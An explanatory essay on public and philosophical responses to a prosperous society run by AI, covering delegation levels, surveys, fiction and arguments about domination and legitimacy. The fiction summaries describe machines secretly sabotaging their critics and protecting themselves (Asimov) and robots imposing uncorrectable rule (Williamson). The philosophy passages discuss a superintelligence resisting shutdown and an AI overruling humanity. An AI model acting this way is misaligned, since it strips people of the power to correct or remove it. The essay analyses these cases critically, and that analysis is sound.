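# How people respond to the prospect of a prosperous world run by artificial intelligence

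## What is being asked when people are offered a prosperous world run by AI

AI-managed prosperity is a world in which artificial intelligence (AI) produces material abundance and makes most of the decisions that shape society. No such world exists, so anyone asking whether people would welcome it has to rely on arguments, novels, opinion surveys, experiments, and the decisions people already leave to machines.

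In a hypothetical poll, a pollster describes a country to 1,000 people and asks whether they would want to live there. An AI system sets the country's taxes and interest rates, divides the health budget, and runs the schools and the power grid. Ten years after the system started, the typical household has twice its old income, far fewer people die of cancer and heart disease, and nobody needs a job to live well. The country still holds elections, and parliament debates and passes motions, but no vote can change what the system decides. Of the 1,000 people, 600 say they would not want to live there.

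It is hard to say what the 600 have refused, because the description contains at least four things a person could react to.

One part of the offer is prosperity, meaning higher incomes and better health. Few people object to a cure for cancer, though some think great wealth spoils a society or uses up the planet's resources.

The prospect also includes the end of necessary work. Economists and novelists use the term *post-scarcity* for a condition in which goods are so abundant that nobody needs to work to live well. A respondent who hates his job sees this as a release, while one who has spent twenty years learning a trade may take it to mean that nobody will need her. Neither reaction has much to do with AI, since a state that paid every citizen a comfortable income out of oil revenue would provoke both.

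Some people would object to being ruled by a machine even if it governed well and they could dismiss it at any time. The pollster also doesn't specify who built the system, so a respondent may assume a technology company did and answer as if the question were about being ruled by that company.

The last feature is that people could not reverse the arrangement. This can also happen without AI. A hereditary monarchy gives its subjects no vote, and Germany's constitution bars amendments to some of its own principles. Philosophers' worry about domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will even if it never does, applies mainly to this feature.

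Each of the four can be present or absent, which makes sixteen possible worlds, and the pollster has compared only one of them with today's world. Suppose that 350 of the 600 would have said yes if a vote every five years could remove the system. Then 750 of the 1,000 would accept the AI, and the 350 object to its permanence, so "most people reject rule by AI" would be a false summary of the poll. The 400 who said yes are just as hard to interpret, because some of them may have been thinking about cancer and passed over the sentence on parliament. Wanting the prosperity and accepting the ruler are different attitudes, and a single question about the whole package cannot measure them separately.

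### A scale of delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that a person or an elected body would otherwise make. It comes in degrees, and a hospital budget can illustrate four of them.

1. *Advice.* The system proposes a budget. The minister signs it, changes it or throws it away.
2. *Decision with overruling.* The system's budget takes effect unless the minister or parliament reverses it.
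3. *Decision with replacement.* Nobody can reverse a particular budget, but voters or parliament can remove the system and install another one, or give the job back to people.
4. *Decision for good.* The system sets the budget every year and no lawful procedure can remove it.

Many countries already run their central banks at something like level 3, but with humans in charge. No minister can reverse an interest-rate decision, but the legislature can rewrite the law that set up the bank. The example also shows that the scale ranks arrangements by how much control people hand over, which need not match how much they mind. Someone who expects politicians to overrule every unpopular budget to help their friends could reasonably prefer level 3 to level 2.

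The scale measures how far people can take back a decision they have given to AI, but not how many decisions they have given away. Permanent AI control of the traffic lights is level 4, but most people would probably find it less alarming than level 2 across the whole of government. People's legal powers can also differ from the control they have in practice. A minister who signs every proposal without reading it has moved from level 1 to something close to level 2, regardless of the law. Similarly, a right to replace the system is of little use once nobody remembers how to run a hospital without it.

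### Attraction, acceptance and resignation

People who say yes can also mean different things. *Attraction* means that a person wants the arrangement and would choose it over the present if the choice were hers alone. *Acceptance* means that she would not have chosen it but finds it tolerable, and would go along if her country adopted it by a fair procedure. *Resignation* means that she expects it to come whatever she thinks, and so sees no use in fighting it.

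Attraction, acceptance and resignation can all lead someone to tick the box beside "I would be willing to live in such a society". If an easy way out appears, the attracted person stays, the resigned person leaves, and the accepting person probably wants to know what everyone else has decided. The distinction matters for politics as well as for measurement, because a government that mistakes resignation for attraction will misjudge how people behave once they have an alternative.

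Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They separate what people think about a thing from what they feel about it and how they act, and warn that none of these translates directly into the others. Drawing on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, they found that the great majority of questions in public opinion surveys are about what people think, meaning their knowledge and evaluative beliefs. Resignation is partly a feeling and shows mostly in behaviour, so research based on such questions could easily miss it.

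### What the company leaders have promised

The country in the example is invented, but the heads of two of the largest AI companies have promised similar prosperity in print. The most detailed version is *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei imagines AI that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields and runs in millions of copies, and he asks what the next five to ten years could bring if everything went right. He suggests that most diseases could be defeated and that, in the best case, poor countries' economies could grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from the natural spread of new technology and half from better economic decisions, such as those that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might make.

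Amodei is less clear about who would be in charge, and his remarks fall at different points on the scale. He does not think governments will, or should, hand economic policy to an AI, even if it could do the job. He suggests that AI could assist judges without replacing them, which is level 1. The AI finance ministers are harder to place, because he asks how to get governments to adopt them while respecting self-determination but does not ask whether a cabinet could overrule one. In a passage on a more distant time, when human labour may no longer earn a living, he suggests an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems judge it makes sense to reward, with that judgement ultimately derived from human values. He offers this as one of several guesses, all of which he says have plenty of possible problems. He names nobody who could overrule the systems,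 and this is the closest his essay comes to the invented country.

His later essays put more weight on human control. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, along with his warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also raised the possibility that democracy may be "the only viable form of government" if humanity is to have a good future with powerful AI. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that any answer to job loss has to provide both income and a sense of meaning, purpose and agency, and that the second is "ultimately more important". He also worried that AI will soon be too capable for either governments or companies to be safely trusted with all of it. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) again described the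 prospect of "a world of abundance and empowerment", but asked the industry to slow down. The plan, as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises it, relies on human institutions throughout: independent evaluators inside the companies, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a similar promise in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the term "singularity" in 2005, according to Fortune (2026), for a period in which AI passes human intelligence and keeps accelerating. Altman wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich enough to consider policies it could never afford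 before. He wanted superintelligence to be cheap and not too concentrated in any person, company or country, and users to be free to act within broad limits that society sets.

OpenAI has since turned this into something like doctrine. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed "universal prosperity" among the company's aims and said that democratic processes, not the laboratories alone, should settle the key decisions about AI. He added that he can imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to trade away some of people's empowerment for resilience against new risks. Six weeks later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, rejected automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous, and gave people the long-term role of "deciding what is worth doing". In August Dean Ball, a member of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, opened the team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age*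 (Ball, 2026). Writing for himself and not for the company, he said the team's overarching question was how to restructure free society so that individual rights and agency survive.

Both men promise prosperity and expect much paid work to disappear, but they also say people should stay in charge, so neither is offering the bargain in the pollster's question. There are still two reasons to ask it.

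First, "people stay in charge" doesn't specify which people. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race. For a reader who shares this suspicion, the choice is between an AI and the executives who own it, rather than between an AI and a parliament.

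The second is that a society could reach level 3 or 4 without anyone proposing it, because each firm or ministry that hands over one more decision gets ahead of those that do not. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) responds to the claim that market forces will push people into ceding control by arguing that an economy ultimately serves what human beings value, and that people, institutions and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency against autonomy. That seems right, but it shows only that people could refuse, not whether they would, which depends on how much they mind ceding control.

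In 2024, Amodei worried that some people would opt out of AI's benefits and fall behind. He thought it wrong to coerce them, but expected the problem to fade because opponents of technology have historically complained more than they have abstained. He qualified this by writing that individuals mostly adopt new technology when the choice is theirs, while the technologies that do get held up, such as nuclear power, tend to be matters of collective political decision. People can decide individually whether to take a medicine, but nobody can opt into a ruler alone. If his generalisation holds, we can expect wide uptake of AI-made goods, but we can infer little about whether the same people would vote for AI government.

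### What each kind of study can show

Dreksler and colleagues trace most of the difficulties in measuring opinion to whom researchers ask and what they ask them. The first two methods below address the problem of whom to ask.

In a *random sample*, researchers draw people from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a register of addresses, so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection. They can then estimate how many people in a country hold a view. With 1,000 respondents, a result near 50% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. That margin does not include error from people declining to answer or from badly worded questions, and the result applies to one country at one time. People in China and India, for instance, are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States or Britain, according to the review.

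An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for small rewards. It is cheap and quick. Researchers weight the answers so that the panel matches the population in age, sex, education and so on, but weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, and people who often take web surveys may well differ from other people in how they feel about computers. Exact percentages from such a panel therefore deserve some suspicion, though comparisons between randomly formed groups within it are more reliable.

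A *vignette experiment* uses such a comparison. Each respondent reads a randomly chosen version of a short description. Half might read about the invented country, and half about the same country with a vote every five years that can remove the system. If 40% of the first group and 75% of the second say they would live there, the power to remove the system accounts for the 35-point difference, give or take sampling error. The design can separate the four components, though usually only one or two at a time.

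In a *conjoint experiment*, researchers can vary many features at once. Each respondent sees two countries side by side, described by the same list of features (how far incomes rise, whether people need jobs, who decides, whether voters can undo the arrangement), with the value of each feature set at random. The respondent picks one country, then does the same for several more pairs. From thousands of choices, researchers estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the probability that people choose a country, averaged over all the other features. Because this measures the effects of prosperity and control on the same scale, researchers can estimate how large a rise in income makes up for the loss of the vote. The average can mislead, because a minority that always rejects a ruler that can't be removed can outweigh a majority that mildly prefers such a ruler, making the result look like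 general dislike.

All of these record *stated preferences*, what people say they would choose. Experiments with real payments try to measure *revealed preferences*, what people choose when the choice has consequences for them. Suppose a participant earns £10 for a correct forecast. He can make it himself, with a 60% chance of being right, or leave it to an algorithm with a 70% chance. Making it himself costs him £1 in expected earnings. If he knows the odds and still does so, that £1 is a *control premium*, the expected earnings a person gives up in order to decide for himself. If he wrongly believes that his own chance is 75%, he is overconfident and doesn't think he is giving up any money, so a careful experimenter also asks him what he believes the odds are. The method is limited because the sums are small and each decision lasts only a few minutes. It also can't test level 4, since the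 participant can always leave.

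## Arguments for and against living under a benevolent AI, in fiction and philosophy

Writers have described comfortable societies run by machines for more than a century, and many of the arguments philosophers now make about AI government appeared in stories first. Fiction can explore life under a ruler that can never be removed, which researchers cannot test by experiment. Stories also fill in details that survey questions leave vague, such as what happens to someone who refuses to live under the AI, though they are not evidence of what most people would choose.

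### Comfort and control in fiction

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and press buttons for food, music, medicine and conversation. Vashti is content with this life, but her son Kuno wants to see her in person. He climbs to the surface without a permit, and the authorities threaten to put him outside for good, where the air would kill him. The Machine has no intentions of its own. A human committee is nominally in charge, but nobody understands the whole Machine any more, so when its repair system breaks down, nobody can fix it and the people underground die. Forster objects to dependence, and his objection applies as much to a power grid that nobody can repair as to an AI. Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment, the piecemeal loss of human influence to AI, have a similar worry.

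Ten human World Controllers, rather than an AI, run the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). They breed people for their jobs, condition them to like those jobs, and supply a drug, soma, for any remaining bad moods. John, who grew up outside this society, tells the Controller Mustapha Mond that he doesn't want comfort and would rather have God, poetry, danger and freedom. Mond answers that John is claiming "the right to be unhappy". John agrees, and he still agrees after Mond says this would include cancer, hunger and torture. The two men disagree about whether happiness is enough, though neither disputes that the citizens are happy.

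Mond also says that the government once gave all of Ireland a four-hour working day and that the only results were unrest and higher soma consumption, so the Controllers deliberately keep people at work. This makes the book hard to apply to AI-managed prosperity. Much of what repels readers is the breeding and conditioning, which a rich society run by AI could do without, and a reader who sides with John may not object to prosperity produced by machines. A novel also can't show how many people would side with him, though surveys in which people rate utopias can give some idea.

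In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the rulers are humanoid robots with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They arrive in a small town offering free trials of their services, but they interpret harm very broadly. They stop people from opening doors by hand, end risky pastimes, and perform brain surgery on those who stay unhappy. The hero finishes the story with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do. The robots' inventor cannot help because he built them so that no human, including himself, could alter the directive.

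Williamson's humanoid robots have a poor idea of what is good for people, and nobody can correct them. The horror of the story comes mostly from the permanence of their rule. If voters could have dismissed them after a year, they would have caused a bad year and perhaps some lasting injuries.

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is more favourable. Four great computers, the Machines, plan the world economy, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Then small errors appear, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal. The World Co-ordinator suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines allowed for the disobedience and made the errors deliberately, because each one causes an opponent to lose his position. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being. The Machines have extended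 it to humanity as a whole, and they protect themselves because humanity needs them. When the Co-ordinator protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic forces and the fortunes of war had always determined that future.

Calvin's reply is a good challenge to anyone who compares AI rule with an idealised democracy, but it proves less than she thinks. People who cannot control the business cycle may still be able to dismiss a finance minister, while nobody in Asimov's world can dismiss the Machines. The Machines also treat their critics mildly only because they happen to have been designed that way, and a system with worse aims could use the same method.

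The most attractive version of life under a benevolent AI is the Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. Its people live without money or compulsory work on ships and artificial worlds run by Minds, AIs far cleverer than humans. They can change their bodies, take up whatever they like, or leave, and one faction breaks away over a war. But in *The Player of Games* (1988), agents of the Culture manipulate a bored champion game-player into helping bring down a foreign empire, and he never learns how much of it they had arranged. The humans' safety depends on the Minds' goodwill and on the right to leave. On a single planet run by one system, people would have nowhere else to go, so the right to leave would be worth much less.

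These five works are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
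| Gratification: AI that fulfils desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against people |

Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope about AI with its matching fear. In the pairing of ease and obsolescence, a machine does all the work in both the hope and the fear, and the difference is whether people feel that they are still directing it. If they are right, a respondent who recoils from a description of life without work may be reacting to a loss of control that isn't in the description.

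Stories probably exaggerate this link because a plot needs conflict, and an AI that sets a hospital budget well, subject to a parliamentary vote every five years, offers little. A Royal Society report on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 found that the prevalent narratives tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes. As a result, very few of the many machine rulers that readers have met can be removed from power.

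### Nozick's experience machine

Philosophers have mostly approached the value of comfort through a thought experiment that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in 1974 and revised in 1989. He asks whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experience you like. You would seem to write a great poem, or to love someone who loves you back, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In the 1989 version, you would plug in for life and forget having done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy would supply machines to everyone, so nobody would need you outside.

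Nozick used the case to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person who lives it.

1. The machine would give a person a more pleasant life than the one she has.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would therefore be better for her.
3. Most people, thinking only of their own good, would refuse.
4. The best explanation for the refusal is that something besides pleasure matters to a person's good, such as contact with reality.
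5. So hedonism is probably false.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that arguing directly from "most people value reality" to "reality is valuable" would be invalid, just as the popularity of wealth does not show that indifference to wealth is wrong. The argument has to be an inference to the best explanation, so it fails if someone finds a better explanation.

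An AI-run world resembles the experience machine in that somebody else's competence gives people a better life than they could have made for themselves. But a patient whose cancer the AI has cured no longer has cancer. Her friends exist, and she knows who sets the health budget, whereas a person in the machine's tank has forgotten that there is a tank. The wish to stay in contact with reality is therefore no reason to refuse AI-managed prosperity. The prosperity is real, and the only thing she and her fellow citizens lack is a part in deciding what kind of society to have.

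In the 1974 book, Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would bring about in the real world whatever a person would have brought about herself. He suggested that the most disturbing thing about all such machines is that they live our lives for us. The result machine is much closer to the invented country with its AI-run budget, but the experiments on Nozick's argument have tested the experience machine.

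It also matters whether the authorship at stake is individual or collective. Under an AI that sets taxes and interest rates, a woman can still choose her husband and write her own novel. She loses her share in collective decisions, which was tiny in a country of fifty million voters. Someone who cares about running her own life may not miss that share, but someone who cares about belonging to a people that governs itself would miss it a great deal. Even she need not object to every degree of delegation, since a family that hires an architect and can dismiss him is still, in an important sense, deciding what house to live in.

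### Is the refusal only status-quo bias?

People may refuse Nozick's experience machine simply because they prefer what they already have. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates this status-quo bias with a field study of electricity customers, some of whom paid more for a reliable supply while others paid less for an unreliable one. When researchers offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group preferred the one they already had, and only 6% wanted what the other group had.

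The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 as a way to detect status quo bias. The experimenter reverses the choice, so that people already have the disputed option and must decide whether to give it up. If they refuse to switch in either case, they are probably favouring whatever already exists rather than judging the options on their merits.

Felipe De Brigard applied the idea to Nozick's case in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He told undergraduates to imagine that, because of a mistake, their whole life so far had been a program in an experience machine, and asked whether they wanted to disconnect. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some students nothing about their real life, some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In another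 version, he told students that real life would be nothing like the life they knew.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias from both sides. In August 2012 he gave seven versions of the case to four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students, with each student answering only one. In the version meant to have the least bias, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he will not remember choosing. The students say which option is better for him. Neither option is the status quo for Boris, and the choice does not affect the students' own lives.

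| Choice | Chose the machine | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 case | 16% | Weijers |
| Reworded case, choosing for yourself | about 32% | Weijers |
| Reworded case, choosing for a stranger | about 44% | Weijers |
| Boris, who has lived half his life in each | 55% | Weijers |
| Already inside, reality not described | 46% | De Brigard |
| Already inside, reality quite unlike your present life | 59% | De Brigard |
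| Already inside, reality is prison | 87% | De Brigard |
| Already inside, reality is wealth in Monaco | 50% | De Brigard |

The two middle figures for Weijers follow from the differences reported in *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), a set of conference slides. They show where the shift of about 40 points came from. Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's wording accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for another 12, and neutralising the status quo for 12. On these figures, status quo bias has a real but modest effect and doesn't explain most of the change.

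De Brigard's results look more dramatic but come from only about 24 respondents per version, and the 13% who chose reality over the machine in the prison case were three people. He also didn't ask his students about Nozick's own version, so comparing their answers with responses to Nozick's version means comparing different samples.

Another problem with reading his results as bias is that a person who leaves the machine loses her family and friends as well as her routine, and wanting to keep one's family is hardly irrational. The philosopher Basil Smith made this objection in 2011, and Weijers later tested a related question by offering 140 Americans recruited online a place in a more enjoyable machine. Of these, 42% said that accepting was best for them. Another 101 read the same offer with the added detail that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and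 68% of them accepted. People seem to prefer reality in large part because their family and friends are in it.

Respondents also don't always accept the rules of the thought experiment. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's test of the original case showed signs of disregarding a stipulation, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which Guido Löhr found failures of imagination in 46% of philosophers who chose reality and 39% of laypeople, so philosophical training apparently doesn't prevent them.

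*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) provides opposing evidence. Boris's life in the machine was far more enjoyable than his real one, so a person could think that reality matters, but less than such a large gain in pleasure. Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 online participants chose reality for him. The questionnaire didn't let participants answer that it made no difference, as a convinced hedonist would have wanted to, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a severe flaw. It is probably less serious than that, because only one of the 73 indicated, when asked to explain their answers, that either life would have done. If most participants had been indifferent, they should also have split about evenly between the two options.

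Together, the experiments suggest that people value reality but will give some of it up for enough pleasure. De Brigard has since restated the opposite case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding risk aversion to status-quo bias as an explanation for refusing the machine. But neither factor easily explains Rowland's result, since the machine was safe and Boris had no status quo to keep.

The variant of Nozick's experience machine most relevant to AI-managed prosperity may be one in which nobody leaves the real world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that improves how life feels without altering what a person perceives, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. An AI government would also leave perception alone, so we should expect fewer people to reject it as unreal than Nozick's case would suggest, though this result doesn't show whether they would object to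 being ruled by an AI.

Status-quo bias does apply to AI rule. Suppose people who had grown up in the invented country were offered a return to human government, with half the income and more deaths from cancer. Many of those who would refuse AI rule today might, in their place, refuse to leave it. Some of the present opposition could therefore fade once such a system was running, whether or not it governed well. The bias would then protect a mediocre AI from removal as effectively as it now protects mediocre politicians.

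Some reluctance is reasonable caution rather than bias, though. Nozick could stipulate that his machine never fails, and Weijers calls it irrational to worry about failure under that stipulation. But Weijers also says that someone offered the machine in real life would be right to demand the best possible evidence that it was safe. Nobody can guarantee that a real AI government will work, and the case for caution is strongest when the choice can't be reversed.

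### Domination by a friendly AI

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people should refuse to live under an AI even if it really were kind and competent. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if we are lucky, the computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow objects that we would still be pets, however kind our owners were.

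He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, the main contemporary defender of republicanism in political philosophy. Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other can make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. Laws and taxes interfere with everyone, but under this definition they need not dominate anyone if citizens can contest them.

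In a hypothetical town, an AI runs the payments, electricity and clinics. In thirty years it has never refused anybody anything. Maria, who owns a bakery there, writes newspaper columns attacking the system. The AI could close her accounts at any time, although it never will.

If freedom means that nobody actually interferes, Maria is completely free. On Pettit's account she is not, because she bakes and writes only as long as the system lets her. Either of two changes would make her less exposed to the AI's will, while leaving her thirty years of undisturbed baking the same. An elected council could have a switch that shuts the AI out of the payment system, and be able to run payments by hand. The AI would keep its powers, but the town could check them, and Maria would be much less exposed. Alternatively, engineers could build the payment system so that no single account can be closed, which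 would remove the AI's capacity to interfere in that area altogether.

A sceptic will ask what Maria has lost in the first version if the chance of interference really is zero. Sparrow gives two answers, one practical and one about status. The practical answer is that people at the mercy of a superior have reason to please it, so Maria might soften her columns, and she might find it hard to plan while wondering how the system will react. This is plausible, but it depends on her doubting that the system will behave well. If she trusts it entirely, only the claim about status remains, which is that she and the AI cannot face each other as equals. I do not think argument alone can settle how much this should weigh against a cure for cancer. People who have worked for an unpredictable boss may well give it more weight than people who haven't.

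In principle, the objection does not apply to AI rule as such, since an AI that parliament could replace would pass Pettit's test. But Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would fail the test even if the law let parliament replace it. The ultimate check on a government is that citizens can overthrow it, and a system much cleverer than they are could stop any attempt. Level 3 on the scale of delegation would then be level 4 in practice. Whether this is right depends on how the system is engineered, and it may be false of systems that are better than officials at setting a budget but no better at resisting a shutdown.

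Sparrow considers a system designed so that it could never want to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could build one, and he wonders whether something with such limits would count as an agent. He also warns that if someone did build it, the machine's fixed idea of our interests could come to differ from our own. Williamson's humanoids illustrate that danger reasonably well.

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck accepts most of Sparrow's argument but rejects its conclusion. He reconstructs the argument in three premises: we should want to be free; if so, we should not want anything to dominate us; and if so, we should not want a friendly super-AI to exist. He then replaces the AI with God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could depose him, so every reason Sparrow gives applies to God as well. Anyone who hopes such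 a God exists has to give up one of the premises.

Luck weakens the first. He compares two futures in which humanity, rich and corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one, the AI cannot act against human wishes, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can overrule humanity and stops the attack. The second future is plainly better, even though it contains domination. So we should want what Luck calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as is compatible with a dominator that steps in only when it is right to. As a human parallel, he cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some degree, because removing their power to do so would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

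The example is effective, but it doesn't show that people should fully accept AI rule. The second future is better for the aliens, but Luck says it is no better for humanity's interests at the time. The example therefore shows that people should sometimes be stopped, but not whether being ruled is good for them. Constitutional courts already stop majorities from doing terrible things, and citizens have some control over who sits on them. The comparison with parents has similar limits, as Luck partly acknowledges. Adults do not have children's vulnerabilities, and children eventually outgrow their parents' control, whereas people would always remain under the AI's.

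The appeal to God also does not persuade the many people who don't want God to exist. For those who do, it raises a question about evidence, because believers take God to be good by definition, while an AI's makers would have to demonstrate its goodness. Luck claims only that if a super-AI were the right kind of ruler, the loss of freedom would not be enough reason to regret its existence. He is not especially confident that it would be the right kind.

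Luck points out the irony that Pettit himself wondered in 1997 whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of republic he recommends, since human officials are so easily corrupted. Someone who lives under a corrupt police force is already subject to arbitrary power, so an accountable AI might reduce the domination they face.

### Who has the right to decide

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that rule by algorithm, which he calls algocracy, could make public decisions less legitimate even while improving them. In his view, a legitimate decision needs both a good result and a procedure that lets the people affected take part and understand what is going on. Algorithms that work on vast amounts of data are hard to follow even when nobody hides anything, so participation and understanding shrink as officials rely on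 them more. Danaher considered both resisting such systems and adapting to them, for instance through human review or by improving people's own abilities, but was not optimistic about either.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) separates two requirements for legitimate government that an AI might fail. For John Rawls, political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, for reasons accessible to all of them. A superintelligence whose reasoning nobody can follow fails that requirement. Jürgen Habermas requires that laws grow out of discussion among free and equal citizens. An AI that explained every decision in simple language might satisfy Rawls, but it would fail Habermas's test because it would still have worked out the law by itself.

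Neither philosopher's principle obviously rules out delegation. Citizens could debate whether to let an AI set interest rates, vote for it, and review the result every five years. They already do something similar with central bankers, whose models few citizens could follow. Handing over more decisions is harder to justify this way, because it leaves citizens less to discuss, until the only question left is whether to keep the system. A generation that voted for permanent AI rule would also be deciding that question for people not yet born.

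*Automatic Authorities* (2024) takes a firmer line, arguing that making a powerful system safe and giving it the right values is not enough to justify using it for high-stakes decisions. The paper holds that the proper goal is to prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI. Until the problems of justifying such power are solved, which may never happen, it argues that we should no more welcome these systems than hand power to a "benevolent but capricious human dictator". This comparison relies partly on the dictator's unpredictability, so the objection would be weaker against a predictable AI, though such an AI would still lack authorisation.

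*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) recalls that defenders of American slavery, among them the politician James Henry Hammond, answered this kind of objection by presenting food and shelter as compensation for lost freedom. The parallel is limited, because slaveholders lived off the people they claimed to look after and lied about how well they treated them, and the AI in the thought experiment does neither. Still, it is a good reason to ask who is describing the arrangement and whether the people who would live under it can refuse.

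### Purpose when every problem is solved

The objections so far concern the ruler. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) raises a problem with the plenty itself. It asks what people would have a reason to do if technology had matured, nobody were oppressed, and machines did everything better than people can.

Bostrom distinguishes two levels of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs and fill their days with activities such as sport, housework, study or bringing up children. Under deep redundancy, these activities lose their practical point as well. A drug keeps the body fitter than exercise does, so a man who runs for his health would need another reason to run. An assistant chooses better presents, and a robot may comfort the baby more skilfully than its father.

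He thinks such a life would still contain pleasure, rich experience and activities that people pursue for their own sake. People could also create artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. Some purposes that don't need to be invented might also survive because they require a particular person. For example, a friend who wants you at her wedding would not be satisfied with a substitute. Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), is also hopeful about a life of games once machines have made human work unnecessary.

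Whether this would satisfy people is partly an empirical question. But the difficulty comes from the end of necessary work rather than from AI rule, since a right to dismiss the AI would not make a pointless jog useful again.

The two issues overlap because governing gives people something to do. Even if an AI would govern better, that may be reason enough for people to govern themselves, just as golfers hit the ball when they could carry it to the hole. But unlike bad golf, bad government harms other people, as when a badly run health service kills patients who never agreed to the risk.

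### The case for a better decision-maker

The best argument for accepting AI rule is that a person has a strong claim to make her own mistakes but a much weaker claim to take part in making mistakes for others. If an AI would divide a health budget so that thousands more patients survived, those who prefer a human minister have to explain to those patients why that preference should count for more than their survival.

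Chen (2015), in *Machine Ruling*, argues that machines would spare societies the risk of choosing unsuitable leaders, make policy fairer, remove layers of management, and preserve experience that is lost when human rulers die. He adds that world wars and economic crises might not happen under interconnected machines. His point about preserving experience is sensible, but his other claims assume that the machines' builders already know how to give them suitable aims. This only moves the risk of an unsuitable leader to when the machines are built.

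The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* makes a more careful moral argument. People find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers and even to contribute to it. Machines that kept to higher standards might discourage some of these lapses. We could lose the freedom to favour our own tribe, but it is not always bad to lose a freedom to behave badly. This resembles Luck's argument about the aliens, with the advantage that the beneficiaries already exist.

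All such arguments are open to an objection that the political philosopher David Estlund raised against would-be expert rulers: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Being right about the budget doesn't by itself give anyone authority over it. I find this convincing against an AI that seizes power because it knows best. It has less force against an AI that voters have appointed, since they can point to the vote.

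Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to keep the power to remove an AI government, because nobody will know in advance whether it is good. Suppose that, compared with a human government, it has a 90% chance of saving 10,000 lives a year and a 10% chance of causing 50,000 extra deaths a year. Over fifty years, appointing it permanently would save an expected 200,000 lives, which is 450,000 from the good case minus 250,000 from the bad one. If voters can remove it after five years, and always judge it correctly, the expected loss from the bad case falls to 25,000 and the expected net number of lives saved rises to 425,000.

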